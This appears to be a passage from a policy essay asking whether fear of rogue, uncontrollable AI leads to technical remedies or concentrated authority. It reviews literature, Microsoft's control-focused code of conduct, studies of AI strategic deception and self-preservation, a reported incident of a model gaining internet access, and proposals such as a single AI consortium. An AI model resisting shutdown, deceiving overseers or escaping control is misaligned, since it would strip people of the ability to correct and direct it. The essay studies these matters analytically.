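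*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper about anti-Blackness and AI safety, makes a claim that is easier to check. It argues that the harms it discusses are missing from the conditions under which leading AI developers' safety frameworks require a company to act. Anyone can test this by reading the frameworks, and the result doesn't depend on the paper's opening argument, repeated from Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, that the AI safety movement has intellectual roots in eugenics. A developer who accepts that the harms are missing could still reply that another policy covers them, or that the frameworks are only for catastrophes.

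### When the remedy follows from the diagnosis

The best reply to criticism of the framing is that the remedy may follow from the diagnosis. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic for a bacterial infection is not showing a bias towards drugs. Similarly, if advanced AI systems will resist correction, and people who lose control of them will never regain it, it is reasonable to conclude that money should be spent on control. Critics who have agreed not to dispute the danger cannot easily object to this conclusion, because they have granted its premise.

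If AI might take over, and technical control would make that less likely, then technical control has a benefit. But whether it is the best policy also depends on what else could go wrong, whether technical control would make it worse, and how much the alternatives would achieve.

Critics who accept the danger must therefore find a remedy that a text left out without giving a reason, and show that it would do some good in a world where AI systems might really take over. If they think the framing puts the wrong remedy first, they must also explain why people can't adopt both remedies. Before blaming the framing, they should rule out more ordinary explanations, such as the cost of the remedy or lobbying against it.

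To show that remedies compete, many critics argue that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues find little support for this. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI addressed bias, fraud and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues also cite data suggesting that public interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while concern about existential risk was rising. Politicians can therefore attend to present harms while others talk about extinction, though we can't tell from these cases how much more attention those harms would have received otherwise.

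Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real. Removing biased and toxic material from training data may reduce present harms while doing little to prevent a takeover, and money spent on it can't be spent on control work.

Swoboda and colleagues also examine what they call the Argument from Human Frailty. According to this argument, AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human failings such as recklessness, ignorance or malice. Its defenders conclude that, because we already have good reasons to guard against those failings, we don't need to devote many resources to takeover scenarios as well. Swoboda and colleagues agree that guarding against human failings would prevent many serious harms, but they think the conclusion goes too far. Its defenders have not shown why we shouldn't do both, and we may need to study takeover scenarios to find out which failings matter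 most. Showing that an institutional remedy is worthwhile is much easier than showing that it should replace technical control.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the total risk of catastrophe is 10 points, with 6 from AI takeover and 4 from people who use AI to seize power. The two outcomes are equally bad, and a government can afford only one of two programmes. The first, technical control, halves the risk of takeover but also makes AI a more obedient tool for whoever is in charge, which raises the risk of a seizure of power by a quarter. The second, an institutional remedy such as independent audits with heavy penalties, cuts both risks by 30%.

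| Programme | AI takeover | Human seizure of power | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Technical control | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Institutional remedy | 4.2 | 2.8 | 7 |

The institutional remedy is better by one point. An adviser who considers only takeover will compare 3 with 4.2 and recommend technical control. The adviser is right that takeover is the larger danger and that technical control protects better against it, but the recommendation leaves people less safe than the institutional remedy would.

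The ranking depends on the numbers, however. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

| Changed assumption | Technical control | Institutional remedy | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover accounts for 8 points and seizure of power for 2 | 6.5 | 7 | Technical |
| Technical control cuts takeover by 80% | 6.2 | 7 | Technical |
| Technical control does not affect seizure of power | 7 | 7 | Tie |
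| The institutional remedy cuts both risks by only 15% | 8 | 8.5 | Technical |
| Takeover is twice as bad as seizure of power | 11 | 11.2 | Technical |

With the original effects, technical control becomes the better choice once takeover makes up more than about 73% of the total risk. The institutional remedy has to cut both risks by more than 20% to remain the better choice. The last row matters because many people think extinction would be much worse than a dictatorship, which might eventually fall. These people can count both dangers and still reasonably prefer technical control.

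When takeover accounts for 8 of the 10 points, the adviser who ignores seizures of power recommends technical control and happens to be right. Seizures of power are a real danger, but including them would not have changed the recommendation. A critic who finds an omission therefore also has to show that it affected the decision.

The ranking depends especially on how technical control affects the risk of a seizure of power. In the original example, the institutional remedy ranks higher only because technical control increases that risk. If technical control reduced the risk even slightly, it would rank higher instead. This is quite possible, since developers might train a model to refuse to help with a coup. Critics who say that control over AI strengthens the powerful therefore need evidence about the kind of control they have in mind.

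The government might also be able to fund both programmes. If their effects multiply, the risk of takeover falls to 2.1 points and the risk of a seizure of power to 3.5, for a total of 5.6. Technical control would then be worth adding to the institutional remedy, even though it raises the risk of a seizure of power from 2.8 points to 3.5.

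## Does the framing favour technical fixes?

If the rogue-agent framing favours technical fixes, people who use it should propose more of them than people who worry about other dangers from AI. A direct test would sort a large set of proposals by the danger each one addresses and compare the remedies. Nobody seems to have done this, but several existing counts supply part of the comparison. They suggest that technical remedies dominate academic papers and companies' rules for their own models, but not published lists of safeguards. The framing is only one of several possible reasons for this pattern.

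### Eighty-one papers on AI out of control

The closest study of the framing itself is a literature review, *AI going rogue?*, by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026). On 27 September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers that mention AI together with "existential risk", "catastrophic risk" or "human extinction", or that use phrases such as "rogue AI" and "uncontrollable AI". The search returned 233 records. They removed 45 duplicates, then rejected 78 records after reading the abstracts and 29 after reading the full papers, which left 81. At least two of the three authors read each paper and filled in a coding sheet.

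The sheet recorded how each paper defines AI and connects it to existential risk, the date and probability it gives for AI escaping control, and which economic, institutional and material conditions it discusses. Bareis and colleagues found that many papers define AI by comparing it with people, and that a considerable share link loss of control to consciousness or some other mental state. Authors often calculate dates and probabilities for loss of control, but "almost no contribution" deals properly with the economic, institutional and material conditions. The typical paper treats AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities keep growing, and leaves out who owns the data centres, who can get chips, and what the largest technology companies want.

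There were a few exceptions. In one paper, Leggett compares uncontrollable AI to the corporate economy, which already manipulates people in pursuit of a single goal, a return on capital. In another, Thorstad argues that physical limits and scarce resources will slow the growth of AI's abilities.

The review gives good reason to think that academic papers on rogue AI neglect corporate power and politics, but it can't show that the framing causes the neglect, because the search terms select for the framing. Someone who collects articles on air accidents by searching for "pilot error" will read a lot about pilots and little about airlines' maintenance budgets. Bareis and colleagues also discarded papers that mention existential risk only briefly, which may be the ones that discuss it alongside corporate power. They had no comparison group of papers on other AI dangers, which might neglect infrastructure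 and politics just as much. They acknowledge that critical authors seem to publish outside the two databases.

More importantly, the coding sheet didn't cover what each paper recommends, and an author can ignore who owns the chips and still propose a law. One reviewed paper proposes basing AI regulation on human rights, such as the rights to life and property. Another concerns early warning signs for the "democratic governance" of AI. Bareis and colleagues describe most of their findings with words like "many" and "few" rather than numbers, so we can't tell how common such proposals are. But they published the full list of papers, so another team could code the remedies.

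Bareis and colleagues conclude that these AI futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise. Their finding about neglected conditions doesn't depend on this judgement about whether the danger is real.

### What researchers work on

A larger review shows a strong technical emphasis in work that has little to do with rogue agents. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched the same two databases on 1 November 2023 for papers on AI or machine learning that also mention safety, robustness or alignment. They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following citations from eleven influential ones, and kept 383.

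They sorted the risks in these papers into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, such as mislabelled photographs in training data. A lack of control enforcement, which includes systems whose goals differ from what people want, came fourth. Undesirable behaviour came last, although it includes the papers on systems that resist correction and those on existential risk. The largest group of methods was new algorithms tested on data. About 10% of the papers offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, often without tests.

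Researchers who worry about mislabelled photographs therefore also propose algorithms, and nobody would say that a rogue-agent framing led them to. But the technical emphasis is partly due to how Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh selected papers. They excluded any paper that didn't express a clear need for safe AI algorithms, which would rule out most papers on liability law. They also left out most preprints and everything on online forums, where many people who worry about rogue AI publish. The review is better evidence of what motivates technical work on safety than of how technical the field is as a whole.

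### What official frameworks recommend

Institutional measures easily outnumber technical ones in the documents that governments, standards bodies and research groups write to guide AI developers. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), a study led from MIT, extracted 831 measures from 13 such documents and sorted them into categories.

| Category | Measures | Share | Largest group in the category |
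|---|---|---|---|
| Operational processes | 295 | 36% | Testing and auditing (127) |
| Governance and oversight | 248 | 30% | Risk management (125) |
| Transparency and accountability | 171 | 21% | Risk disclosure (44) |
| Technical and security | 101 | 12% | Safety engineering (38) |
| Unclassified | 16 | 2% | |

Measures in the three non-technical categories outnumber technical ones by seven to one. Alignment, the technical remedy most closely tied to the rogue-agent framing, accounts for only nine measures, or 1%.

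The ratio exaggerates the difference because some operational measures are technical work. If we count testing and auditing, monitoring after release, and incident response as technical, the technical share rises to 37%. If we count every operational measure as technical, it reaches 48%, still less than half.

The institutional measures are also rather narrow. Saeri and colleagues note that the documents focus on organisations that develop or deploy the most capable systems and give less attention to regulators, purchasers, users and affected communities. Much of the "governance" consists of companies supervising themselves through risk committees or internal registers. Distributive remedies hardly appear. Plans to redistribute windfall profits are given as an example in a group of eight measures, drawn from three documents, on protection against conflicts of interest. The closest thing to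 a relational remedy is a group of 19 measures on users' rights and recourse. Since the documents cover many kinds of AI risk, the rogue-agent framing probably isn't the main reason these remedies are so rare.

The selection bias here runs in the opposite direction from that in the review of safety papers, since people who write governance frameworks tend to list governance measures. Two documents, from the American standards agency NIST and the British government, supply 45% of the total. Saeri and colleagues also warn that how often a measure appears may not reflect its importance or how many organisations adopt it.

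The data could support a better test. Seven of the documents, containing 539 of the measures, state which risk each measure addresses. One of these documents recommends a system for validating alignment as a response to AI that pursues its own goals. A single example is weak evidence, but a researcher could sort all 539 measures and see whether technical ones make up a larger share of the responses to rogue AI than of the responses to fraud or discrimination.

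### What people do after an incident

When AI has already harmed someone, people use remedies that those frameworks leave out. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find and classify responses to AI incidents in 9,705 news articles. The model found responses in 6,893 articles and assigned 23,994 labels, 9,629 of which (40%) fell outside the MIT categories. The researchers added categories for legal enforcement, financial and market measures, withdrawing or restricting a product, and denying responsibility.

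A court fined two lawyers a total of $5,000 for citing six cases that an AI system had invented. Air Canada faced a $482 refund after an incident with its chatbot, which it then suspended.

The 40% includes companies that removed a feature and companies that denied any fault, so it isn't the share of institutional remedies. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of framing, because these incidents left survivors who could sue an identifiable company, and a catastrophe might not. Still, the gap suggests that experts who draw up safeguards in advance tend to overlook courts and compensation, whichever danger they have in mind.

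### Where people work

Staff numbers give a rough idea of how funding is divided between technical and other work. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that AI safety organisations employ the equivalent of about 600 full-time staff on technical research and 500 on non-technical work, such as policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical share therefore fell from 75% to about 55% in three years, while warnings about losing control of AI became much more prominent. If the framing were pushing other remedies aside, we would expect the technical share to have risen.

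The estimates are rough. McAleese searched for organisations, visited their websites and guessed how many of their staff work on safety. Readers objected that the list misses many technical researchers at universities. A researcher at one policy centre said that perhaps only a quarter of its 25 listed staff belonged in the count. Both corrections would raise the technical share, possibly by a lot, and we don't know whether similar errors affected the 2022 figures. "Non-technical" is also a broad label that covers both campaigns for a pause and research on liability.

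### Microsoft's code of conduct

In 2026 companies turned the fear of losing control into rules for their own models. In February, for example, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) listed loss of control among the dangerous abilities the company looks for in its most advanced models, along with helping people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out destructive cyberattacks. Microsoft defined loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control so far that people can no longer reliably direct it, modify it or shut it down.

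On 14 September Microsoft went further and opened a public consultation on a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which it announced in Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). The 37-page draft should guide the development of models from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). It covers only the models that Microsoft builds itself, according to Gibson's *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters that it was a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, 2026).

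THE Journal, a technology magazine, reported that month that Microsoft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and completing a task. A model must accept shutdown and fail at a task rather than get around the rules. This fits the rogue-agent framing, in which the danger is a system that puts its own aims or its assignment ahead of the people in charge, and the remedy is to build one that defers to them.

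This is technical control, since Microsoft intends to change how its models behave. But a code of conduct for models will naturally focus on models, so we can't infer that Microsoft would oppose a liability law or outside audits. In an earlier statement about "humanist superintelligence", Microsoft AI also proposed a remedy that concerns what it builds. It preferred systems that work within limits and tend to specialise in one field over "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". Keeping to this would mean not building the most worrying kind of agent, which is as much a business decision as an engineering one.

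### How regulators should divide their resources

A regulator with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on rogue AI. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three authors independently rated how well each study measured the property, how much of the property it covered, and whether the results would apply outside the laboratory, and they settled disagreements by majority vote.

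Overall, they judged loss of control to be "weakly plausible", a rating that describes the quality and direction of the evidence rather than how likely loss of control is. Experiments have produced worrying signs, mostly in artificial settings, and no study rated highly on whether its results would apply in the real world. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, and AI has become much more capable since then.

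Uuk and colleagues advise regulators to give loss of control as much attention as the evidence warrants, neither dismissing it nor "diverting resources from risks with stronger evidentiary foundations". They recommend that regulators keep investing in the capacity to evaluate AI systems. Some of that investment would also help address misuse, because abilities such as persuasion matter there too.

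They argue, however, that regulators should not demand the same standard of proof for loss of control as for a simpler risk, because its complicated causal structure may make the evidence look weaker even when the danger is just as great. This is reasonable, but it makes "in proportion" hard to apply. The head of an AI office with twenty inspectors could cite the paper to justify assigning either two or eight of them to loss of control.

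Three of the six authors, including Uuk, work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned on the dangers of advanced AI. Their warning against diverting resources is more notable because a critic would not expect it from them. Their recommendations are not purely technical, since they include incident reporting and independent evaluators as well as more realistic tests. They made these recommendations even though they studied only systems that actively resist control, and left out cases in which people gradually hand over decisions because of competition or misplaced trust.

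### Other explanations for the technical emphasis

Academic papers may emphasise technical fixes simply because computer scientists propose remedies from their own field. Bareis and colleagues found that most authors in their review were computer scientists or engineers, and suggest that this may be why engineering concepts dominate. The papers about mislabelled data support this explanation. So does the work of Cappelen and colleagues, three philosophers who started from the same hostile agent but found arguments for liability and for giving AI systems rights.

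Researchers' training can't fully explain why they favour technical fixes, however. Hendrycks and colleagues brought the same training to all four sources of catastrophe they wrote about, yet they called for a greater proportion of technical effort against rogue AI than against the other three. This is some of the best evidence that framing affects which remedies people propose, although rogue AI may simply require more technical work. Training and framing can also reinforce each other, since a student convinced that the danger lies inside the machine has a good reason to study computer science.

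Funders' preferences are harder to assess because none of these counts tracks individual grants. We can't tell whether donors choose technical projects because of the framing or because such projects are easier to judge. A donor who wants results within two years, for example, may prefer an experiment to a campaign for a law that could take ten. The fivefold increase in non-technical staff suggests that donors don't strongly prefer technical work, but some of those staff work in government bodies, such as the European AI Office, that don't rely on donors.

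The third explanation is that companies adopt the measures they can take on their own. Microsoft could draft its code without asking a legislature, and can revise it the same way. A liability law needs votes, and the companies it would bind can lobby against it.

The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement on extinction, helped to draft California's SB 1047. According to Bareis and colleagues, the bill would have created an oversight board, required safety testing and made large technology companies legally liable. They cite it as an example of alarmist framing in policy. Yet two of its three main elements were institutional remedies, and the third, testing, would have been a legal duty. Someone who looked only at the measures in force after Governor Newsom vetoed the bill would find voluntary company policies, and might blame the framing for the absence of a law that people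 who feared an AI catastrophe had proposed.

SB 1047 covered catastrophic harm in general, including harm from people misusing AI, so it isn't a pure example of the rogue-agent framing.

### People who think technical work will come too late

The main counterexample to the idea that the framing leads directly to technical fixes is MIRI, which holds the framing as firmly as anyone. It now expects alignment research to come too late and wants a worldwide ban. McAleese's lists reflect the change. MIRI's technical research group closed in 2024, and from that year MIRI appears among the advocacy organisations, near PauseAI and ControlAI.

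MIRI changed its remedy while keeping its view of the danger, so the framing alone can't have determined its choice of remedy. Even so, MIRI turned to a prohibition that governments would have to enforce on every laboratory in the world, rather than to liability or shared ownership.

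## Does the framing favour concentrated authority?

Critics see proposals such as MIRI's worldwide ban as part of a pattern in which people who believe humanity's survival is at stake let a few officials or companies hold powers that nobody would otherwise grant them. International relations scholars have a theory of how this happens, which they developed for national security and later applied to AI.

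### How a threat to survival can justify unusual powers

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory of securitisation in *Security* (1998). In this theory, a speaker claims that something the audience values, usually a nation, faces a threat to its survival that ordinary politics can't deal with. If the audience accepts the claim, it will tolerate measures it would normally refuse, such as secrecy, rule by decree or mass surveillance.

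The theory draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin, who pointed out that people can do things by speaking. A registrar, for example, marries a couple by pronouncing them married. We judge the pronouncement by whether the registrar had the authority and used the right form, not by whether it is true. Buzan and his colleagues study declarations of danger in the same way, setting aside whether the danger is real. On their account, politicians can securitise a real danger as easily as an invented one.

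Declaring something a security threat doesn't always work. Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, lists three conditions that Buzan and his colleagues thought would help: the speaker uses the language of security, which stresses survival and urgency; the speaker has some authority with the audience; and the threat has features that make the claim believable, as tanks massing at a border would. Even then the audience may reject the claim, in which case the speaker has made only a "securitising move".

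Stritzel complains that the theory is vague about the audience. It is often unclear whose agreement matters, what counts as persuading them, and whether the model applies at all to a dictator. The same difficulty could arise with AI if a company's chief executive convinced a president that AI threatens humanity while most voters and legislators remained doubtful. Under the theory, it is unclear whether the president's agreement would be enough.

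Alarm is also easily mistaken for securitisation. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) counts the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction as an example of securitisation, but the statement contains no request for exceptional powers. It compares AI to pandemics, among other risks, and governments handle much of the risk from pandemics through routine work such as vaccination.

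### Enemies, risks and ordinary politics

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells examined 25 American texts on AI from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. They distinguished two ways of treating AI as a security matter: as a threat or as a risk. A threat involves direct harm, usually from an identifiable enemy, and justifies exceptional measures. A risk is a condition that might lead to harm later and justifies precautions such as safety margins. In ordinary politics, by contrast, people weigh AI's dangers against other things they want.

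They found more warlike language where the enemy was another country. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which mentions China 696 times, militarisation made up 11% of the codes they assigned and regulation 3%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, militarisation made up less than 2% and regulation 20%.

One of their counts seems to give the critics limited support. Across the texts, the code for "catastrophic" appears together with "control" 41 times and with "regulation" 19 times. But "control" is the more common code, and the difference is smaller as a rate: "control" appears with "catastrophic" about six times per hundred uses, compared with about four for "regulation". "Control" could also refer to export controls or arms control just as easily as to controlling an AI system.

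Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also suggest which policies depend on securitisation. A duty to report how a company trained and tested a model does not depend on it, because drug companies and aircraft makers already accept similar duties. But securitisation is probably necessary for a system in which a government or international agency registers, monitors and controls every AI above a certain capability. This distinction offers a rough way to sort the policies proposed or adopted in response to catastrophic risk.

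Some writers prefer the language of risk to the language of threats, but Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, are less sure that it is safer, because a threat can end, while officials who guard against anything that might one day lead to catastrophe never finish. They cite Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), in which this reasoning leads to surveillance of the whole planet. They also distrust appeals to "humanity", because somebody has to decide what humanity needs, and that may be "a global security elite" from already powerful countries. Their essay identifies these dangers but doesn't show that they have occurred in AI policy.

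Institutions may matter more than language. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) compares the United States, the European Union and China, and argues that all three describe AI as a security threat but respond differently, depending on their existing institutions. If so, the same warning could lead to a powerful central agency in one country and product rules in another.

### Three manifestos

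Oldenburg and Papyshev's study is the one that most directly links fear of rogue AI to central control. They compared MIRI's *The Problem* with the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which wants affected communities to lead research. The comparison covered four dimensions: the future each text imagines, its view of the social order, the role it gives to science and technology, and how much people can still change.

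Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that MIRI's solution "implicitly privileges technocratic governance and centralised global coordination". Andreessen trusts entrepreneurs and markets, while DAIR wants marginalised communities to take part in decisions. Oldenburg and Papyshev also find that each of the three texts presents a bad future as nearly certain unless people adopt its own remedy, which leaves little room for other remedies.

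This is a fair reading of MIRI, which would let experts judge when to lift its proposed ban. But with one text from each camp, we can't separate the effect of fearing a rogue AI from the views of one organisation. The comparison also measures centralisation by what the texts propose rather than by who would end up with power. The free market Andreessen advocates might leave the most capable systems with the few companies that can afford to train them.

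Oldenburg and Papyshev see similar assumptions in official policy, but their evidence for this is weaker. They argue that Biden's executive order reduced governance to technical containment by tying its requirements to the computing power used in training. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells treat the order's reporting duty as ordinary politics. This second reading fits better, since the order covered much more than the most powerful models. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they don't know whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other channel, and suggest that future researchers interview the people involved.

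### A plan for a single AI project

Some people who fear extinction have openly proposed concentrated authority. In *Taking control*, Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI sets out a plan written for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit (Miotti, 2025). He wants governments to found a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which "would be the world's only artificial general intelligence project" and would work in closed facilities on an isolated network. Whether anyone else could build an AI system would depend on how many arithmetic operations they used to train it.

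| Computing power used in training | Who may build the system | Who must approve it |
|---|---|---|
| Below the "danger threshold" | Anyone | Nobody |
| Between the two thresholds | Companies that can show it is safe | A regulator certified by the consortium |
| Above the "moratorium threshold", initially 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Only the consortium | The consortium's researchers and world leaders |

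Miotti describes the upper limit as roughly the size of ChatGPT. The consortium would enforce this limit and lower it as better methods let developers do more with the same computing power. Biden's order, issued in the same year as the summit, set its threshold a hundred times higher, and crossing it triggered a duty to report rather than a ban.

Regulators would also have a "kill switch". They would monitor data centres and have a direct line to AI developers and cloud companies, so that officials could order them to stop training a model or withdraw it from the public. Miotti suggests regular drills, in which a government might have OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. Countries that refused to join could face sanctions and restrictions on buying advanced chips.

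Miotti presents all this as a way to spread authority. He quotes Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's AI taskforce and objected that a few private companies were making decisions that could affect every life on Earth. The consortium would answer to many governments and benefit the whole world. But *Taking control* gives no voting rules for member states and names no court where a company could appeal. The consortium would also set the acceptable level of risk, supervise the regulators who apply it to companies, and run the one project exempt from the limit. A more careful design would at least give these jobs to separate bodies.

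Miotti cites polls in which 78% of British respondents wanted a "global watchdog" for powerful AI and 82% of Americans didn't trust technology executives to regulate it. ControlAI commissioned the British poll. Even taken at face value, these answers support a body that watches AI developers, which is a much smaller step than giving one body the sole right to build the most powerful systems.

### Having the technology and forbidding it

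The consortium would have the authority both to possess the most advanced AI and to forbid it to others. Critics often treat these two powers as one. MIRI's ban involves only the power to forbid. Governments would gain inspectors and the means to punish violations, but nobody would have a superintelligence.

The difference between a ban and a consortium matters if the wrong people take over. Someone who captured the inspectorate under a ban could harass rivals or let a friend build in secret, but would still have to develop the AI. Capturing the consortium might give them a working system immediately, along with the legal means to stop anyone else from building one. Governments could also use a ban's inspections to spy on businesses or hold back poorer countries.

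The rogue-agent framing supports banning advanced AI more strongly than it supports letting a chosen institution build it. If an advanced AI will escape whoever builds it, it will escape a consortium too, and Miotti admits that experts don't know how to control such a system. To justify the consortium, he must also assume that careful researchers can learn to control it if nobody is racing them. Others add the premise that a hostile country will build the system if their own doesn't. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Such a programme would concentrate authority over AI about as much as possible, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite the recommendation as an example of what treating AI as a national security matter can lead to.

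### Howard's objection

Critics have also objected that milder rules concentrate power. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by a group of researchers, many with links to OpenAI or Google, proposed safety standards for the most capable models and raised the possibility of licensing them. Howard (2023) replied in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that such rules could create an imbalance of power severe enough to destroy society.

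Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, argues that nobody can make a general-purpose model safe for every use, any more than a manufacturer can make a computer that is useless for blackmail. He concludes that rules requiring safe models will limit the public to a restricted service, while the staff of a few companies keep full access to the models themselves. If AI becomes extremely powerful, he argues, so will those staff, and they can use their models to build better ones faster than any outsider. He expects ambitious people to try to steal the models, join the companies or get onto the licensing board, which might become the most powerful group in the world.

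Howard is mainly concerned with the case where AI becomes as powerful as its developers hope, because exclusive access to it would matter most then. If progress stalls, he thinks strict rules would be unnecessary but tolerable. He would regulate high-risk uses, require people to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, secure equipment such as DNA printers, and support open models that anyone can download and study.

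Supporters of licensing can reply on several points.

Howard argues that developing a model cannot be harmful, because models only "calculate numbers" until someone uses them. People who fear a rogue agent reject this claim. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days that autumn after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The episode shows that a developer can have a problem before releasing anything to the public, though it doesn't show that the model had hostile goals. Rules that apply only to use would come too late for problems that arise before release.

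Open models help attackers as well as defenders. Howard expects the defenders to win because most people are well-meaning and many experts would be looking for weaknesses. That is plausible for software, where a programmer can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, but less so for a new pathogen, which might spread for months before anyone had a vaccine. A developer also cannot recall an open model that proves dangerous, since other people will have copies.

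The two sides also disagree about how much surveillance a limit on computing power requires. Howard notes that people can train models by linking ordinary gaming computers over the internet, so officials would eventually have to monitor those too. Miotti replies that the most advanced AI needs special chips in a few large data centres. Both cite the same paper by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, Miotti for its methods of monitoring chips and Howard for its warning that policing personal computers would be unacceptable. Miotti's answer holds only while dangerous systems need more computing power than scattered machines can provide.

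Finally, companies stand to profit on both sides of the argument, including Howard's. He points out the industry links behind *Frontier AI Regulation*, but *Open Questions On Open Weights* lists Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and Meta among more than a hundred companies that signed a letter in favour of openly available models. OpenAI also signed, but Anthropic did not. Nvidia has an obvious reason to want more of these models, because it sells the chips people run them on.

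Critics can make Howard's point without sharing his view that models are harmless until used. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons. He objects that, in the name of safety, a few private companies are coming to decide who can work on the most advanced systems. He proposes a public research commons with enough resources to compete, a partly distributive remedy. The commons would help with scrutiny, but it would also add another developer to the race, which gives people who want everyone to slow down a reason to hesitate.

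Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that the public should decide how much risk is acceptable, but that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over this decision and used talk of existential risk and an arms race to justify their own standards. Their complaint applies equally to Miotti's consortium and to a company that sets its own limits while no government sets any.

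### What three states did

American states have responded to catastrophic risk without creating anything like a licensing board. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. According to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), an article by the news site The Paypers, New York will require similar frameworks from 1 January 2027, give developers 72 hours to report a critical incident, and fine them up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, beginning in 2028.

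These laws are a reasonable test of the critics' charge, because legislators had loss of control in mind as well as misuse. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. Yet Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would call the duties these laws impose ordinary politics. State officials learn more about what companies are doing, auditors and employees gain some power to expose them, and developers still decide whether to build a model. The laws also avoid the harm to newcomers that Howard expected from licensing, since New York's applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

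The laws show that a legislature can take the possibility of rogue AI seriously and still pass an institutional remedy. Their supporters might have chosen differently without political constraints. After the veto of SB 1047, for example, some Californian legislators may have settled for disclosure because they couldn't get more.

### Whose control?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The name is misleading because the administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the *Washington Examiner*. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external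 auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would not make new frontier models generally available until its misuse filters improved. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

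On the same day, British prime minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. A statement from his office, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), proposes a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

| Initiative | Who gains authority | Who can check them |
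|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Company safety teams, outside auditors, and the officials who set deadlines | Auditors can check the companies, but the commitments are voluntary |
| Super Intelligence Force | The director of national intelligence and the White House | Congress, through hearings and its control of spending |
| Anthropic's delay | Amodei and the company's managers | The company's board; outsiders have no vote on when the delay ends |
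| Manchester Compact | Governments that sign it, and whoever carries out the independent checks | National parliaments; other checks depend on the agreement reached |

Burnham's principle of human control could apply to every row of this table, since an intelligence chief, a chief executive and an elected parliament are all human. It doesn't specify which of them should be in charge. His proposed independent checks are more informative because they would limit the people who control AI as well as the AI itself.

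These cases don't fit well with the idea that fear of a rogue AI is the main reason for concentrating authority. If it were, we would expect the leaders who voice that fear most strongly to ask for the most power. Trump put the intelligence chief in charge of AI less than three weeks after calling fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in September. Burnham, who warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, asked for disclosure and outside scrutiny. There are too few cases to establish a pattern, and Burnham's compact is still a proposal.

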